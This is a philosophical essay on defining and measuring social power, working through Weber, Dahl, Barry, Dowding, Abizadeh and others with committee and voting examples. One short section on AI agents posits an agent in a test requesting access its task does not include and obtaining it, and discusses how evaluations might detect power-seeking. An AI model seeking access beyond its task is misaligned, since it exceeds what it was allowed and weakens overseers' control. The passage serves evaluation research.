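# Social power as a robust capacity to shape what others do: how to define it and measure it

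## What a claim of power says, and why one success does not prove it

Social power is an agent's capacity to obtain outcomes through or over other agents, especially by affecting what they do. An employer who can set her staff's hours has some social power, as does a government that can collect a tax or a teacher who can get a class to settle. Sociologists and political scientists have long tried to find out who has power and how much, while philosophers have asked what it is. Morriss and Pansardi, in *Power*, trace the philosophers' questions to disputes that began outside political philosophy, which may explain why the concept is still marginal in that field.

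Claims of power are hard to check because an observer only sees particular people getting, or failing to get, particular things. In *The role of power in social explanation*, the philosopher Torsten Menge (2017) imagines a boss who can get her employees to work late only when they are in a generous mood. If she asks on a good evening, she gets the extra hours she wanted, and gets them because she asked. Menge nevertheless thinks it would be wrong to credit her with power, and that seems right, because on any other evening they would go home, and she cannot control their mood. On a view that Menge describes as generally accepted, power must be robust, meaning that the agent's actions must make a difference to what others do across a range of circumstances, not only the actual ones.

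One could say that the boss has a small power, which works only on evenings when her employees feel generous. Whether we call this power matters little, as long as the claim includes that condition. It is a mistake to observe one such evening and report, without the condition, that she can make her employees work late.

She did affect them, because they would have left at the usual time if she had said nothing. We can call this influence, which means that one agent actually changes what another does or thinks on a particular occasion. Power is a capacity, and it is related to influence roughly as a glass's fragility is related to its breaking, since a glass can be fragile for decades without breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) quotes the sociologist Steven Lukes, who calls power a potentiality "that may never be actualized", and the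 political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who points out that the word is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, both meaning "to be able".

It follows that someone can have power and never exercise it, like a manager who has never had to dismiss her staff but who they know could. *On the Concept of Power* (Parietti, 2015) reports that critics call the contrary view, that power exists only where someone visibly uses it, the "exercise fallacy". Someone can also exercise power and fail. In Menge's example, a teacher's directions to an unruly class get no results one morning because other factors work against them, but she keeps the capacity that her position gives her. So neither one failure nor one success is enough to establish whether someone has power.

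An old objection to capacities of this kind is that if we identify a power by its effects, citing it seems to explain nothing, just as it explains nothing to say that opium sends people to sleep because it has a dormitive power. In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, one of the standard treatments, Peter Morriss concludes that power cannot be a crucial term in scientific explanations of politics. Menge replies that we understand many explanations of this form, such as that the glass broke because it was fragile. He adds that even if a capacity causes nothing by itself, an agent has it only because of something else that does cause things. The glass is fragile because of its structure, and the manager has power because a payroll office and a security desk will act on her decision. The reply seems sound, but it means that anyone who attributes power owes some account of its basis, and Menge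 himself doubts that the usual candidates are stable enough.

### What Weber and Dahl leave to be settled

The most widely used definition of power comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defines power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship will be able "to carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. He adds that any quality of a person and any combination of circumstances may put someone in a position to impose his will in a given situation.

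Weber also mentions a Bedouin chief who levies contributions from the caravans that pass his stronghold. An observer who sees one caravan pay can't tell whether the merchants had no choice or thought the sum a fair price for a safe road. If they were content to pay, nobody resisted, and the payment doesn't show what would have happened to merchants who refused. Even if these merchants refused at first and then gave way, they may have done so only because they were short of water or travelling without guards. The definition refers to a probability, and one payment is compatible with both a high and a low probability.

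Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, was writing a generation later, when his colleagues were arguing about whether a small elite ran the United States. In *The Concept of Power*, he gives the intuitive idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He arrives at this idea through the example of a man on a street corner who silently commands all the drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say that he has power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who diverts traffic from its usual course does have power over drivers. The man on the corner falls short of power because his command has no effect, whereas Menge's boss falls short because the effect of her request depends on a mood.

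Dahl then puts the idea into numbers. Let *p*₁ be the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and *p*₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power, for that action and that response, is

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

In his example, a student named Jones has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request does not change that chance, so *M* is zero. A threat to fail Jones in the course raises it to about 99 in a hundred, so *M* is 0.98.

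A bystander who doesn't know the stipulated probabilities sees only that the teacher threatened Jones and Jones read the book. If Jones is the idle student that Dahl describes, this was 99% likely to happen. It was also 99% likely if Jones is a keen student who had a 99% chance of reading the book anyway and was unmoved by the threat. The teacher has nearly complete power over the reading in the first case and none in the second, but the observation fits both equally well. Repeating the same observation doesn't help. If the teacher threatened a hundred students like Jones and nearly all of them read the book, the bystander would have a good estimate of *p*₁ but still no estimate of *p*₂. Menge makes a similar point about a boss whose employees regularly do as she says, since they may have their own motives for doing it.

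The formula also leaves open which occasions the probabilities range over. Suppose the employees in the generous-mood case are generous one evening in five, always stay on those evenings if the boss asks, and never stay otherwise. Her *M* is 1 if we count only the generous evenings and 0.2 if we count all of them. Dahl's definition allows either figure, so whoever applies it has to decide which one answers their question. Parietti quotes a formula from the philosopher John Searle that settles part of this choice. For Searle, A has power over S with respect to an action only if A can intentionally get S to do what A wants, "whether S wants to do it or not". The boss fails this condition because her employees stay only when they are feeling generous.

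Parietti makes the more basic objection that all these definitions are circular. "Can" means "has the power to", so a definition that says A has power if A can get B to do things says that A has power if A has the power to get B to do things. This is a fair criticism of Dahl's wording, but it matters less for testing claims of power. A test needs conditions under which we may say that someone has power, and Parietti himself observes that such formulas state those conditions, which makes them closer to an empirical theory than to a definition of the concept.

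Both definitions concern power-over, the capacity to get one's way with particular other people. Another tradition starts from power-to, the capacity to bring about an outcome. Thomas Hobbes called a person's power his present means to obtain some future apparent good, and Hannah Arendt called power the human ability to act in concert. A person can have either kind of power without the other. A boss with no power over her own staff may still be able to get an order out by Friday by hiring agency workers for the night. An official may be able to make every applicant queue for hours but have no power to get the applications decided.

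Lukes at first resisted defining power as power-to because he thought this hides the conflict that makes power worth studying. He later came to treat power-over as one kind of power-to, the capacity to impose one's will on others. Parietti agrees, arguing that a power over someone that is not a power to do or obtain anything is no power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that others, including Pitkin, hold that the two expressions have different meanings and that a single account of both is a mistake. The unified view is useful for checking claims because it requires anyone who says that A has power over B to specify what A has the power to do. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* similarly holds that agents have power with respect to an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs, and that outcomes may include the shape of their relations with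 other people.

### Why anyone wants to know

Morriss asks why we need the concept of power, a question that writers on power tend to skip. Lukes sets out Morriss's three answers in *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes 2012), a dialogue with the political scientist Clarissa Hayward. The answers affect almost every choice that a tester later faces.

People want, first of all, to get things done, so they need to know what they and others can bring about. Lukes cites the political philosopher Brian Barry's remark that the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. A briber cares only about a fairly narrow part of the future. If an official can deliver the vote next month, it hardly matters to the briber whether he would keep his influence under another government. Similarly, a customer waiting for an urgent order might be satisfied with the boss of the generous employees, if there were good reason to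 expect the employees' mood to last the week.

People also want to assign responsibility for outcomes that affect others' interests, and looking only at what someone did deliberately misses much of that responsibility. Lukes gives the example of city officials who could do something about poor people's lack of decent housing but do nothing, perhaps without seeing a problem. He counts them as powerful because we can hold them responsible, so he wants a concept of power that includes inaction and unintended effects. But responsibility for a particular outcome does not always require power. If an employee stays late at the boss's request and misses the last train, the boss may owe him an apology, even though she could not have kept him there on another night.

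Morriss's remaining purpose is to judge a society by how far its institutions leave citizens free from the power of others and how far citizens can meet their own needs. Unused power counts heavily in this judgement. A law that lets landlords evict at will matters even in a year without evictions. The judgement should also cover a wide range of circumstances, since tenants who keep their homes only because their landlords feel kindly are in much the same position as the boss whose staff work overtime only out of generosity.

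Lukes adds a political purpose to the list, arguing that holding people to account in politics concerns the future as well as the past. Hayward shares his interest in criticising unfair constraints, but she concludes that the language of power should cover constraints for which no identifiable agent is responsible. Their disagreement shows that a purpose narrows the choice of concept but does not determine it.

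Lukes and Haglund (2005) argue in *Power and Luck* that every conception of power is normatively loaded, including those presented as purely analytical. Dowding, in *Why should we care about the definition of power?*, accepts that many definitions do not compete with one another but denies that all are equally valid. We can accept both points. Our values may well determine whether we ask about the official's power next month or under any government that might come to office. Once we have chosen the circumstances, whether the official would carry the vote in them is a question of fact, which two people can investigate together even if they disagree about whether he ought to carry it.

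### From people to artificial agents

The same gap between episode and capacity appears in research on AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps by acting on software and, increasingly, on people. Researchers claim that such systems have or seek power, and some have formally defined these terms, but evaluations record episodes. Suppose that in one test an agent asks an employee for access that its task does not include, and the employee grants it. The log shows that the agent influenced the employee, but not whether the employee would have granted the access to anyone who asked, or whether the agent would have got it from someone more careful. Running the test a thousand times adds little if a simulated employee is just as obliging each time. Even a robust capacity to obtain access would not show that the agent was seeking power, because power-seeking concerns how an agent chooses,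 and an agent can fail to get power it seeks or hold power it never sought.

For a person or a machine, getting from the episode to a justified claim of power takes several steps:

1. State the claim: whose power, over which people and which outcomes, with whose help and against whose opposition.
2. Remove luck, by finding out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.
3. Decide about inaction, that is, whether an agent who gets its way without lifting a finger has power or merely benefits.
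4. Vary the circumstances. For the boss this means asking on a bad evening.
5. Examine the support, meaning the other people whose cooperation makes the agent's directions effective, and what would make them withdraw it.
6. Measure, if the earlier steps have left something definite enough to put a number on.

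## Stating the claim in full: who, over what, with whose help, against whom

"She has power" is incomplete, just as "she is late" is incomplete until we know what she is late for. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, defines an agent's social power as her capacity to effect outcomes of some type, with the assistance of certain agents and despite the resistance of certain others, within a given structural context. We can take that context to mean the rules, offices and expectations that surround everyone involved. The definition has four places to fill: the agent, the type of outcome, the helpers and the opponents. The last two may be empty, since someone may need no help or face no opposition.

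To "effect" an outcome here means to accomplish something one wants, not merely to cause it (Abizadeh 2025, *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*). A man who takes out his wallet to give alms, and so attracts a robber, has helped to cause the robbery but has not exercised power over the robber. A would-be leader who orders people to march and gets a loud refusal has caused the refusal without effecting it. The outcome in a claim of power should therefore be one that the agent could get if she favoured it, whether or not she ever does.

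### One committee chair, several claims

Suppose a town committee of five awards small grants by majority vote. The chair has one vote, and under the rules she alone decides which applications reach the agenda. Ahmed always votes as she recommends. Bell votes for every application from a youth club and against all others. Costa and Dunn vote against whatever the chair supports. A clerk circulates the agenda and pays out the grants, but the council's finance office can stop payment by freezing the budget.

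Nobody can yet say whether the chair "has power". Once we fill the places, each claim has a definite answer.

| Outcome | Helpers | Opponents | Can the chair bring it about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee approves a youth club's grant | Ahmed, Bell | Costa, Dunn | Yes, by three votes to two |
| The committee approves a youth club's grant | None (Ahmed and Bell are away) | Costa, Dunn | No, she loses by two votes to one |
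| The committee approves a sports club's grant | Ahmed | Bell, Costa, Dunn | No, she loses by three votes to two |
| A sports club's application stays off the agenda | The clerk | All four members | Yes, because the agenda is hers alone |
| A youth club receives its money | Ahmed, Bell, the clerk | Costa, Dunn, the finance office | No, because the finance office can freeze the budget |

The answers also depend on the agent and the context. If Costa takes the chair for an evening, he gains control of the agenda, but he doesn't gain Bell's vote for a sports club. He gains Ahmed's vote only if Ahmed follows whoever is in the chair. If Ahmed instead follows the regular chair personally, she keeps her influence over him when she leaves office. If the town changes the rule so that a grant needs four votes out of five, the chair can no longer secure money for youth clubs, even though no member has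 changed their mind.

A claim that an agent has power "with the assistance of" others is informative only if those others would in fact help in the circumstances under discussion. If it meant only that the agent would succeed provided they helped, almost anyone would have the power to do almost anything. A pensioner, for example, would have the power to seize the town hall with the assistance of the army. How long the helpers would go on helping is a separate question.

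### Power over people, and power despite them

Abizadeh rejects the view, held by many theorists, that all social power is power over others. He traces it to a confusion found as early as Weber, whose definition of power includes getting one's way despite resistance. If all social power overcomes resistance, then every powerful agent defeats somebody, and it seems natural to call this power over that person. Abizadeh quotes a passage from 1640 in which Hobbes moves directly from resistance to superiority. Hobbes observes that one man's power resists and hinders the effects of another's, and concludes that power is simply the excess of the one above the other.

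Power over people differs from power despite their resistance, as the committee example shows. When the chair gets a youth club's grant approved, she does it despite Costa and Dunn, but she has no power over how they vote. They vote as they please and are outvoted. She does have power over Ahmed, who changes his vote when she tells him to and doesn't resist.

One could say that Costa and Dunn are under her power in another sense, because they have to live with the result. It is reasonable to say this of a majority that always wins. This sense concerns what happens to them, whereas Dahl's formula and most others in the power-over tradition concern what they do. A claim should specify which of the two it is about.

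Abizadeh also rejects the assumption that led to the confusion, that social power must include the capacity to overcome resistance. He argues that power is social because it consists in a relation between agents within a social structure, and that relation may be one of assistance. He credits Arendt with drawing attention to this. Suppose Costa and Dunn resign and two supporters of youth clubs replace them. The chair now meets no resistance over youth clubs, but it would be odd to say that she has therefore lost her power to get them funded.

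A defender of Weber can reply that the resistance need not be actual. The chair can get her way despite resistance if she would still get it were somebody to resist, and someone who succeeds only while nobody minds is like the boss whose staff stay late only when they feel generous. This reply is right about many of the claims we care about. But nobody can overcome resistance from everyone, so the defender still has to say whose resistance counts, and the claim has a place for opponents so that this can be specified. Weber's clause seems to work better as a demanding way of filling that place than as a condition on all social power. A claim that names no opponents can be true, but it is weaker, and its wording should make that clear.

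### Needing help

Abizadeh distinguishes three ways of having power with others: joint intentional action, strategic coordination and non-strategic coordination. In the committee, Ahmed, Bell and the chair might agree on a plan to fund a youth club and carry it out together. Without a plan, each might decide how to vote by predicting what the others will do. Or each might just vote for what they like, and the votes might add up to a majority.

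The last of these looks least like power. Bell doesn't take instructions from the chair and would vote for youth clubs under any chair. One could argue that a person who needs other people's help has power only if she has power over the helpers, and that otherwise she is just lucky to have their help. The best argument for this is that the chair's success seems to depend on Bell. If Bell changed her mind, the chair could do nothing about it.

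Abizadeh describes a case that counts against this argument. A victim lies tied up in the boot of a car near a cliff, and three assassins push the car over. Any two of them could have done it together, but none could have done it alone, and none controls the others. If needing help from people one doesn't control cancelled power, none of the assassins would have had any power to kill the victim, even though together they killed him. Abizadeh concludes that each has some power with others, though none has it unilaterally. In *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021), Abizadeh and Vetta similarly hold that each voter in a unanimous vote among three people contributes to the result.

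The case shows that an agent can have power through people she does not control, though that power may not be secure. Bell's independence is still a good reason to name her in the claim.

The distribution of helpers can also matter more than the distribution of votes. Abizadeh argues in *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* that members of permanent minorities, such as Francophones in Canada, would have less voting power than others if their votes merely had equal formal weight. Similarly, each of the five members of our committee has one vote, but Dunn can't get money for a chess club if only Costa agrees with him.

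Pansardi argues instead that power-to and power-over "refer to the same social facts" (quoted in *Conversation analysis and power*), because both consist in changing someone else's incentive structure and obtaining a specific outcome. This fits Ahmed if he votes to win the chair's approval. It is harder to apply to Bell, whose reasons for supporting youth clubs have nothing to do with the chair. Pansardi could reply that the chair changes Bell's situation by putting an application in front of her, since Bell cannot vote for a grant that is not on the agenda. But in that sense the youth worker who filled in the application form also has power over Bell, and "power over" no longer distinguishes the people who can get Bell to do things. It seems better to keep power-to and power-over separate and allow that they often occur together.

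Abizadeh also holds that power over people and power with people can each be the basis of the other. The chair's power over Ahmed gives her a vote she can combine with Bell's. Because Bell reliably votes for youth clubs, the chair can also make demands of the people who run them, who know that their grant depends on her proposing it.

### People who neither help nor resist

Niko Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, keeps the helpers but thinks the rest of Abizadeh's form needs to change. He objects, among other things, that the form makes all agential power social power. This seems to follow from allowing the sets of helpers and opponents both to be empty. Suppose the chair can burn her private notes of a meeting. She needs no help and nobody would object, so her capacity fits the form with both sets empty, yet it doesn't seem social.

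Kolodny replaces the opponents with "patients", in the old sense of those who undergo something. An agent's social power with respect to an outcome is then her capacity to bring it about with the assistance of helpers, *thereby affecting* certain patients. The definition no longer mentions resistance. Abizadeh counts the chair's capacity to burn her notes as a limiting case of social power. Kolodny's definition excludes it if nobody is affected, provided that the set of patients can't be empty.

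Abizadeh's 2025 paper suggests how he might respond. He writes that in a social context even the power to lift boulders is partly due to others not being disposed to prevent it, because of the property regime, for example. Likewise, the chair can burn her notes partly because the law treats them as hers. This is true, but it supports Kolodny's complaint as much as it answers it, because if burning one's own notes is social power, the word "social" excludes very little. Kolodny's form has a problem too. Almost anything one does affects somebody slightly, as when smoke from the notes annoys a neighbour, so the form needs some limit on what counts as affecting people.

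A more important difference appears where the forms agree that the agent has power. Suppose a day centre for old people applies for money to repair its heating, and the chair keeps the application off the agenda. The people who use the centre never learn that it applied. They neither help the chair nor resist her, so they appear nowhere in Abizadeh's form, although it correctly counts this as an exercise of power. In Kolodny's form they are the patients. If we want to know who is responsible for the cold rooms, or whether the town's arrangements are fair, they are the first people to mention. The sociologist Dennis Wrong had gone part of the way towards Kolodny's form by defining power as the capacity to produce "intended and foreseen effects on others", as quoted in *Power and Integrated Health Care*. His definition doesn't mention resistance either, but it would leave out patients whom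 the agent had not thought about.

Kolodny's form can give the same description to two powers that anyone testing a claim needs to tell apart. Suppose two chairs can both close the day centre, one only if the treasurer doesn't object and the other even if he fights it. The outcome and the patients are the same, and the helpers may be too, so the form doesn't distinguish the two powers. A tester could treat the treasurer's objection as one of the circumstances in which she tries out the claim, and Kolodny's definition doesn't rule this out. But it is simpler to keep a place for opponents and add another for patients. Kolodny may be right that resistance has no part in what makes power social, but it can still be part of a full description of a particular power.

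### Determining whether something happens

Pablo Gilabert's definition, from *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, is wider than either. He develops it by criticising the philosopher Rainer Forst, who understands power as the capacity to influence the reasons on which others think and act. Gilabert objects that a dictator who has a dissident shot exercises power over him without giving him a reason to do anything. He adds that a death threat moves people only if they think the person making it can carry it out, so the power to threaten depends on a belief in the power to kill.

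Gilabert's own definition is that, in certain circumstances, an agent has power over a subject, with respect to an outcome, to the extent that she can voluntarily determine whether the subject exists or behaves in a way that generates the outcome. The subject may be another person, a thing or the agent herself. Kolodny's objection does not apply to this definition, because Gilabert means it to cover agential power in general, including a farmer's power over a river and anyone's power over their own temper.

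For our purposes, it improves on the four places in a few ways. It allows for degrees. If Ahmed follows the chair's recommendation only nine times in ten, her power to fund youth clubs is a little less than complete, and Gilabert's "to the extent that" lets us record this. He also suggests specifying when the agent has the power and when the outcome would occur. Following the economist Amartya Sen, he lets an outcome include the process that leads to it. The chair may be able to get a youth club's grant through on a quick vote but not after an open debate, so a claim about "approval" is ambiguous unless it specifies the process.

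Saying that someone determines whether something happens implies that she can both ensure it and prevent it. The chair can prevent a sports club from getting a grant by leaving its application off the agenda, but she can't ensure that it gets one, so it would be misleading to say that she determines whether sports clubs get grants. She can do both for youth clubs. People often say that someone "controls" a decision when she can only block it. The easiest way to avoid this mistake is to write the power to ensure an outcome and the power to prevent it as separate claims.

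On the other hand, the definition has no place for helpers. We would have to include them in the circumstances, or under two of the fifteen questions that Gilabert lists for studying a power, which concern the resources it uses and the conditions that enable or disable it. Someone who worked through all fifteen would eventually find Bell. But a claim can fit the definition without mentioning her, so it is safer to give helpers an explicit place, as Abizadeh does.

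### A template

Putting these together, a complete claim of social power looks like this:

> In circumstances **C**, during period **T**, agent **A** can bring about outcomes of type **O**, by doing **M**, with the help of **H**, even if **R** resist, and this affects **P**.

The full claim about the chair is: "Under the present rules and membership, until the May elections, the chair can get the committee to approve a youth club's grant by putting the application on the agenda and recommending it, with the votes of Ahmed and Bell, even if Costa and Dunn vote against it. This affects the club's members and the other groups that want the same money." If a power is less than certain, the claim should also include how often the agent would succeed. If a place in the claim is empty, it is better to write "nobody" than to leave it out, because otherwise a reader can't tell an agent who needs no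 help from one whose helpers the writer forgot.

People probably leave out the helpers more often than any other part of the claim, and the standard definitions encourage this. Dahl's formula includes A, B and what each of them does, but not a third person whose cooperation A needs. If a local paper reports that the chair "can get youth clubs funded" without mentioning that she needs Bell's help, its readers may expect her to manage it after Bell retires.

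The other common mistake is to leave the outcome type too broad. Weber's phrase "his own will", for example, covers every outcome at once. Suppose the reporter has watched the chair win six votes in a row, all on grants for youth clubs, and writes that she controls the town's grants. The reporter has evidence about youth clubs but none about the sports club, which will lose. The outcome type can also be too narrow. "The committee approves £2,000 for the Riverside youth club on 4 March" describes a single event, so a claim about that outcome alone could not be tested a second time.

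## Separating what an agent brings about from what it would have got anyway

Suppose a committee member has been on the winning side in ninety-nine of the last hundred votes. She may have a lot of power, or her colleagues may want the same things she does. Brian Barry's essay "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" offers a way to tell which, starting with what would have happened if she had not tried to influence the votes.

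Lukes and Haglund quote Barry's definitions. Power is a person's ability to "change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been in the direction he desires". *Luck* is the probability that he gets what he wants without trying, and *decisiveness* is the amount by which trying increases that probability. *Success*, the probability that he gets what he wants if he does try, is therefore the sum of the two:

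success = luck + decisiveness.

If a council has a 60% chance of resurfacing a street anyway, and a resident's petition would raise the chance to 70%, her success is 0.7, of which 0.6 is luck and 0.1 is decisiveness. Barry uses the same subtraction as Dahl's formula for *M*, but applies it to the chances of an outcome the agent wants rather than the chances that another person will do something.

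For Barry, how much power someone has depends on how much opposition he can overcome, that is, on the range of "unfavourable distributions of preferences within which he is decisive". Having powerful friends with the same interests makes someone luckier but not more powerful. In Lukes and Haglund's example, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get what it wants more often, but that alone does not give it more power.

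### A three-person vote

Suppose Evans sits on a committee of three that decides by majority, and every member must vote for or against. If both her colleagues agree with her, she gets the result she wants whichever way she votes, so we can count this as luck. If exactly one agrees, her vote decides the result. If neither agrees, she loses.

Suppose that each of the two colleagues agrees with her with probability *p*, and that they decide independently. Then both agree with probability *p*², exactly one agrees with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and neither agrees with probability (1 − *p*)².

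| | Each colleague agrees with probability 0.5 | Each colleague agrees with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree (luck) | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Exactly one agrees (decisiveness) | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Neither agrees (Evans loses) | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Success (luck + decisiveness) | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Evans goes from winning three votes in four to winning nearly all of them, although the voting rule hasn't changed. She still has one vote out of three, and she can still overcome one opponent but not two. On Barry's definition her power is therefore the same in both columns.

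Her decisiveness, however, has fallen from 0.50 to 0.18, because her colleagues now seldom leave the decision to her. An observer who measured her power by how often her vote decided the outcome would conclude that she had lost most of it when her colleagues came to agree with her. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, note that success and decisiveness both depend on the voting rule and the voters' behaviour. Freixas and Pons, in *Using the multilinear extension to study some probabilistic power indices*, extend such calculations to any yes-or-no voting system in which people vote independently with known probabilities. Turning these figures into an index of voting power is a separate task.

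The assumption that the colleagues vote independently also matters. Suppose each colleague agrees with Evans half the time, but the two always vote together. She then wins half the votes by luck, loses the other half, and is never decisive. The rule still gives her the deciding vote if they ever disagree, so on Barry's definition she has kept her power. If they have not disagreed in thirty years, this power may seem theoretical, and whether to count it depends on whether we think a disagreement between them is a circumstance worth considering.

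The table suggests an answer to the question in Barry's title. If Evans were certain that her colleagues would always agree with her, she could give up her vote and lose nothing. The less sure she is that they will agree, the more reason she has to want power as well as luck.

### Doing nothing and doing the opposite

Barry's definition of luck compares trying with not trying, whereas the table compares voting one way with voting the other. In *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, van den Brink and Steffen (2012) use "Barry luck" or "brute good luck" for getting what you want without acting, like someone who wants to be rich and is lying on a beach when a seagull drops a diamond in his lap. They use "action luck" for acting and getting the corresponding result when a different action would not have changed it. They trace action luck to Laruelle and Valenciano, who they think wrongly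 presented it as Barry's idea.

Suppose that Evans can stay at home, that a tied vote defeats a proposal, and that each of her two colleagues independently agrees with her with probability 0.5. If she wants the proposal to pass but stays at home, it passes only if both colleagues support it, with probability 0.25. If she attends and votes for it, the probability is 0.75. Her attending and voting adds 0.50, which equals her decisiveness in the table.

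If she wants the proposal to fall, however, her luck is 0.75, because without her it falls unless both colleagues support it. Voting against it leaves the probability at 0.75, because she still needs at least one colleague to oppose it. If exactly one does, the proposal falls on a tie without her and by a majority with her. Her vote against therefore makes no difference compared with staying at home, but it is decisive half the time compared with voting in favour.

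Both calculations are right. We should compare Evans's vote with staying at home if we want to know what she gained by turning up. To find out what she could have done, we should consider all her options, including voting in favour, which would sometimes have carried the proposal. Anyone who reports that she "made no difference" should therefore state what she would have done instead.

Even with the comparison specified, differences in power are hard to see when others usually agree with the agent. Suppose now that a coin toss settles ties, and that Evans's colleagues decide without her when she is absent. If each agrees with her with probability 0.9, she gets her way 90% of the time when absent. Attending as an ordinary member raises this to 99%, and attending as a dictator, who decides alone whenever she is present, raises it to 100%. Her presence adds nine percentage points in the first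 case and ten in the second. If each colleague agrees with her only half the time, attending adds 25 points for an ordinary member and 50 for a dictator. It is therefore easier to tell which of the two she is by observing her among people who disagree with her.

Van den Brink and Steffen also find an inconsistency in Barry's account. Suppose a man without a vote shouts "yes" from the public gallery, and the proposal passes. Because he tried, his success doesn't count as luck, which Barry defines as getting what you want without trying. If all success that isn't luck is decisiveness, he was decisive. They suggest also counting success as luck when the person tried but the attempt wasn't critical to the result. This removes the inconsistency, but so does reading Barry's definition strictly as a comparison of probabilities. The man would have had the same chance of getting his way if he had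 kept quiet, so his luck equals his success and his decisiveness is zero. The inconsistency arises only if we classify each occasion by whether he tried.

Brute good luck becomes important when people decide in turn. Van den Brink and Steffen describe an organisation in which a proposal passes from one official to the next, and any of them can reject it. Suppose there are three officials, each equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal. The third sees only the quarter of proposals that the other two have approved, and her decision on those is final. Her colleagues reject the rest, and she would have rejected half of those too, so she gets the outcome she wants by luck on another 37.5% of all proposals. Altogether she gets the outcome she wants 62.5% of the time, but she makes the decision only 25% of the time. Measuring her power by how often she gets the outcome she wants would credit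 her with rejections that her colleagues made.

### Dowding's systematic luck

The political scientist Keith Dowding adopted Barry's distinction and used it to argue about who has power in society. He proposes, "rather clumsily" by his own account, that we hold the world as it is and change only the other actors' preferences. A person's power is the probability that she gets what she wants if she acts, across all the possible worlds this produces. Lukes and Haglund report that he concludes that an actor's luck and decisiveness vary with other people's preferences, while her power stays the same.

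This fits Evans, whose two colleagues can agree or disagree with her in four combinations. She gets her way in three of them, so if we weight the combinations equally, her power is 0.75 whether her actual colleagues are friendly or hostile. It makes sense to hold the rest of the world fixed, since otherwise we might credit her with the power she would have under different rules.

Taken literally, though, the definition gives the man shouting in the gallery a power of 0.5 if he watches three voters whose preferences vary evenly, because they will do what he wants half the time. The definition excludes the luck of having friendly colleagues, but it still counts cases in which someone would have got what she wanted without acting. We can correct this by subtracting those cases in each possible world. The man's power is then zero, and the corrected definition is close to Barry's idea of counting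 the preferences against which someone is decisive.

The instruction to vary other people's preferences also needs a limit. Dahl's teacher can make Jones read the book by threatening to fail him, but only because Jones would rather pass. If we vary that preference too, the teacher loses her power in all the worlds where Jones doesn't care about passing. It seems better to vary only what people want on the question at issue, here whether Jones likes the book. Dowding's account seems to require this too. He defines social power as the ability to deliberately change other people's incentives, and an incentive works only on someone who wants or fears something.

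Dowding therefore looks for power in people's resources. In an interview with Zan Boag for *New Philosopher* magazine, he lists information, authority, the ability to make threats and offers, and the ability to change incentives for everyone at once, as a government does when it taxes salt. He adds reputation, giving the example of a schoolboy whose stubbornness eventually makes a bully leave him alone. On this view, people who have few resources but keep getting what they want are lucky.

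Some people regularly get what they want because of their place in society, and Dowding calls this *systematic luck*. In the interview he traces the idea partly to British farmers after the Second World War. They were about 2% of voters and were not concentrated in marginal constituencies, yet both Conservative and Labour governments often did what the farmers wanted. One explanation was that farming was strategically important, so the government wanted much the same things as the farmers.

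Dowding's best-known example is capitalists. Drawing on the political scientist Adam Przeworski, he argues that elections and short time horizons prevent any government from moving to a socialist economy. Capitalists therefore get the economic system they want without intervening. Dowding accepts that they may also be powerful, and his test is whether they can respond when somebody challenges their interests. If they can't, they were only systematically lucky.

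This is a useful test, because it tells us to look for a situation in which interests diverge. But it makes the example harder to classify than the label suggests. Dowding also says that politicians may avoid harming business because they are afraid that businessmen would intervene. If the fear is well founded, the businessmen could respond to a challenge, and so by his own test they have power, even in years when they do nothing. Part of what looks like systematic luck may therefore be unused power. (Whether they can have power simply because outcomes track their preferences, apart from anything they do or could do, is a further question.)

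Dowding's wider aim was to warn against the "blame fallacy", the assumption that if some people are powerless, powerful people must be stopping them. A group may fail because of a collective action problem, in which all its members would gain if enough of them acted, but each has reason to leave the work to others. For example, the tenants in a block may all want the landlord to mend the lift, but each may wait for someone else to organise the complaint. If nobody does, the landlord saves the money without having done anything to divide them.

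### Whether power keeps the luck going

Lukes and Haglund agree that benefiting from an arrangement does not prove that someone has power over it, and they warn against blaming every bad outcome on scheming by the powerful. But they think "systematic luck" is the wrong description of capitalists' position.

One of their arguments is that luck explains nothing. The word means chance or fortune, they say, and attributing inequality to either leaves it unexplained. A single match between someone's interests and an outcome may be luck, as when she wins a lottery. If the match continues for decades, something must be maintaining it, and they think this is "the continuing reproduction of unequal power".

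In the interview with Boag, Dowding replies that luck isn't only chance. Someone who wins a million dollars at odds of a thousand to one seems luckier than someone who wins a thousand dollars at ten million to one, although the smaller win was far less likely. This shows that how lucky we call someone depends partly on the size of the benefit, but both winners took part in a lottery, so it doesn't show that there can be luck without chance. Barry's definition of luck as how likely someone is to get what she wants without trying provides a better reply. If Evans's colleagues are certain to agree with her, her luck is 1 even though no chance is involved.

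That reply saves the term, but if "lucky" means only that farmers would have got their subsidies without doing anything, the term classifies their success without explaining it. If Dowding is right, the explanation is that governments had their own strategic reasons to support farming. Lukes and Haglund are therefore correct that calling a group lucky is not enough. Dowding did go on to explain the farmers' success, but the word "luck" makes it easy to leave the explanation out.

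They also object that the label depoliticises inequality by making it look like fate when it is the result of laws and choices. They compare Scandinavia, which has a history of social democratic government, with other capitalist countries. All of them have to attract investment and compete abroad, but they differ in how they distribute income and provide welfare, so the capitalists' advantage can't be a fixed consequence of capitalism. The comparison suggests that politics can change how much capitalists get, though the countries differ in many other respects too. It doesn't show how much of what capitalists get in a given country depends on their own actions there.

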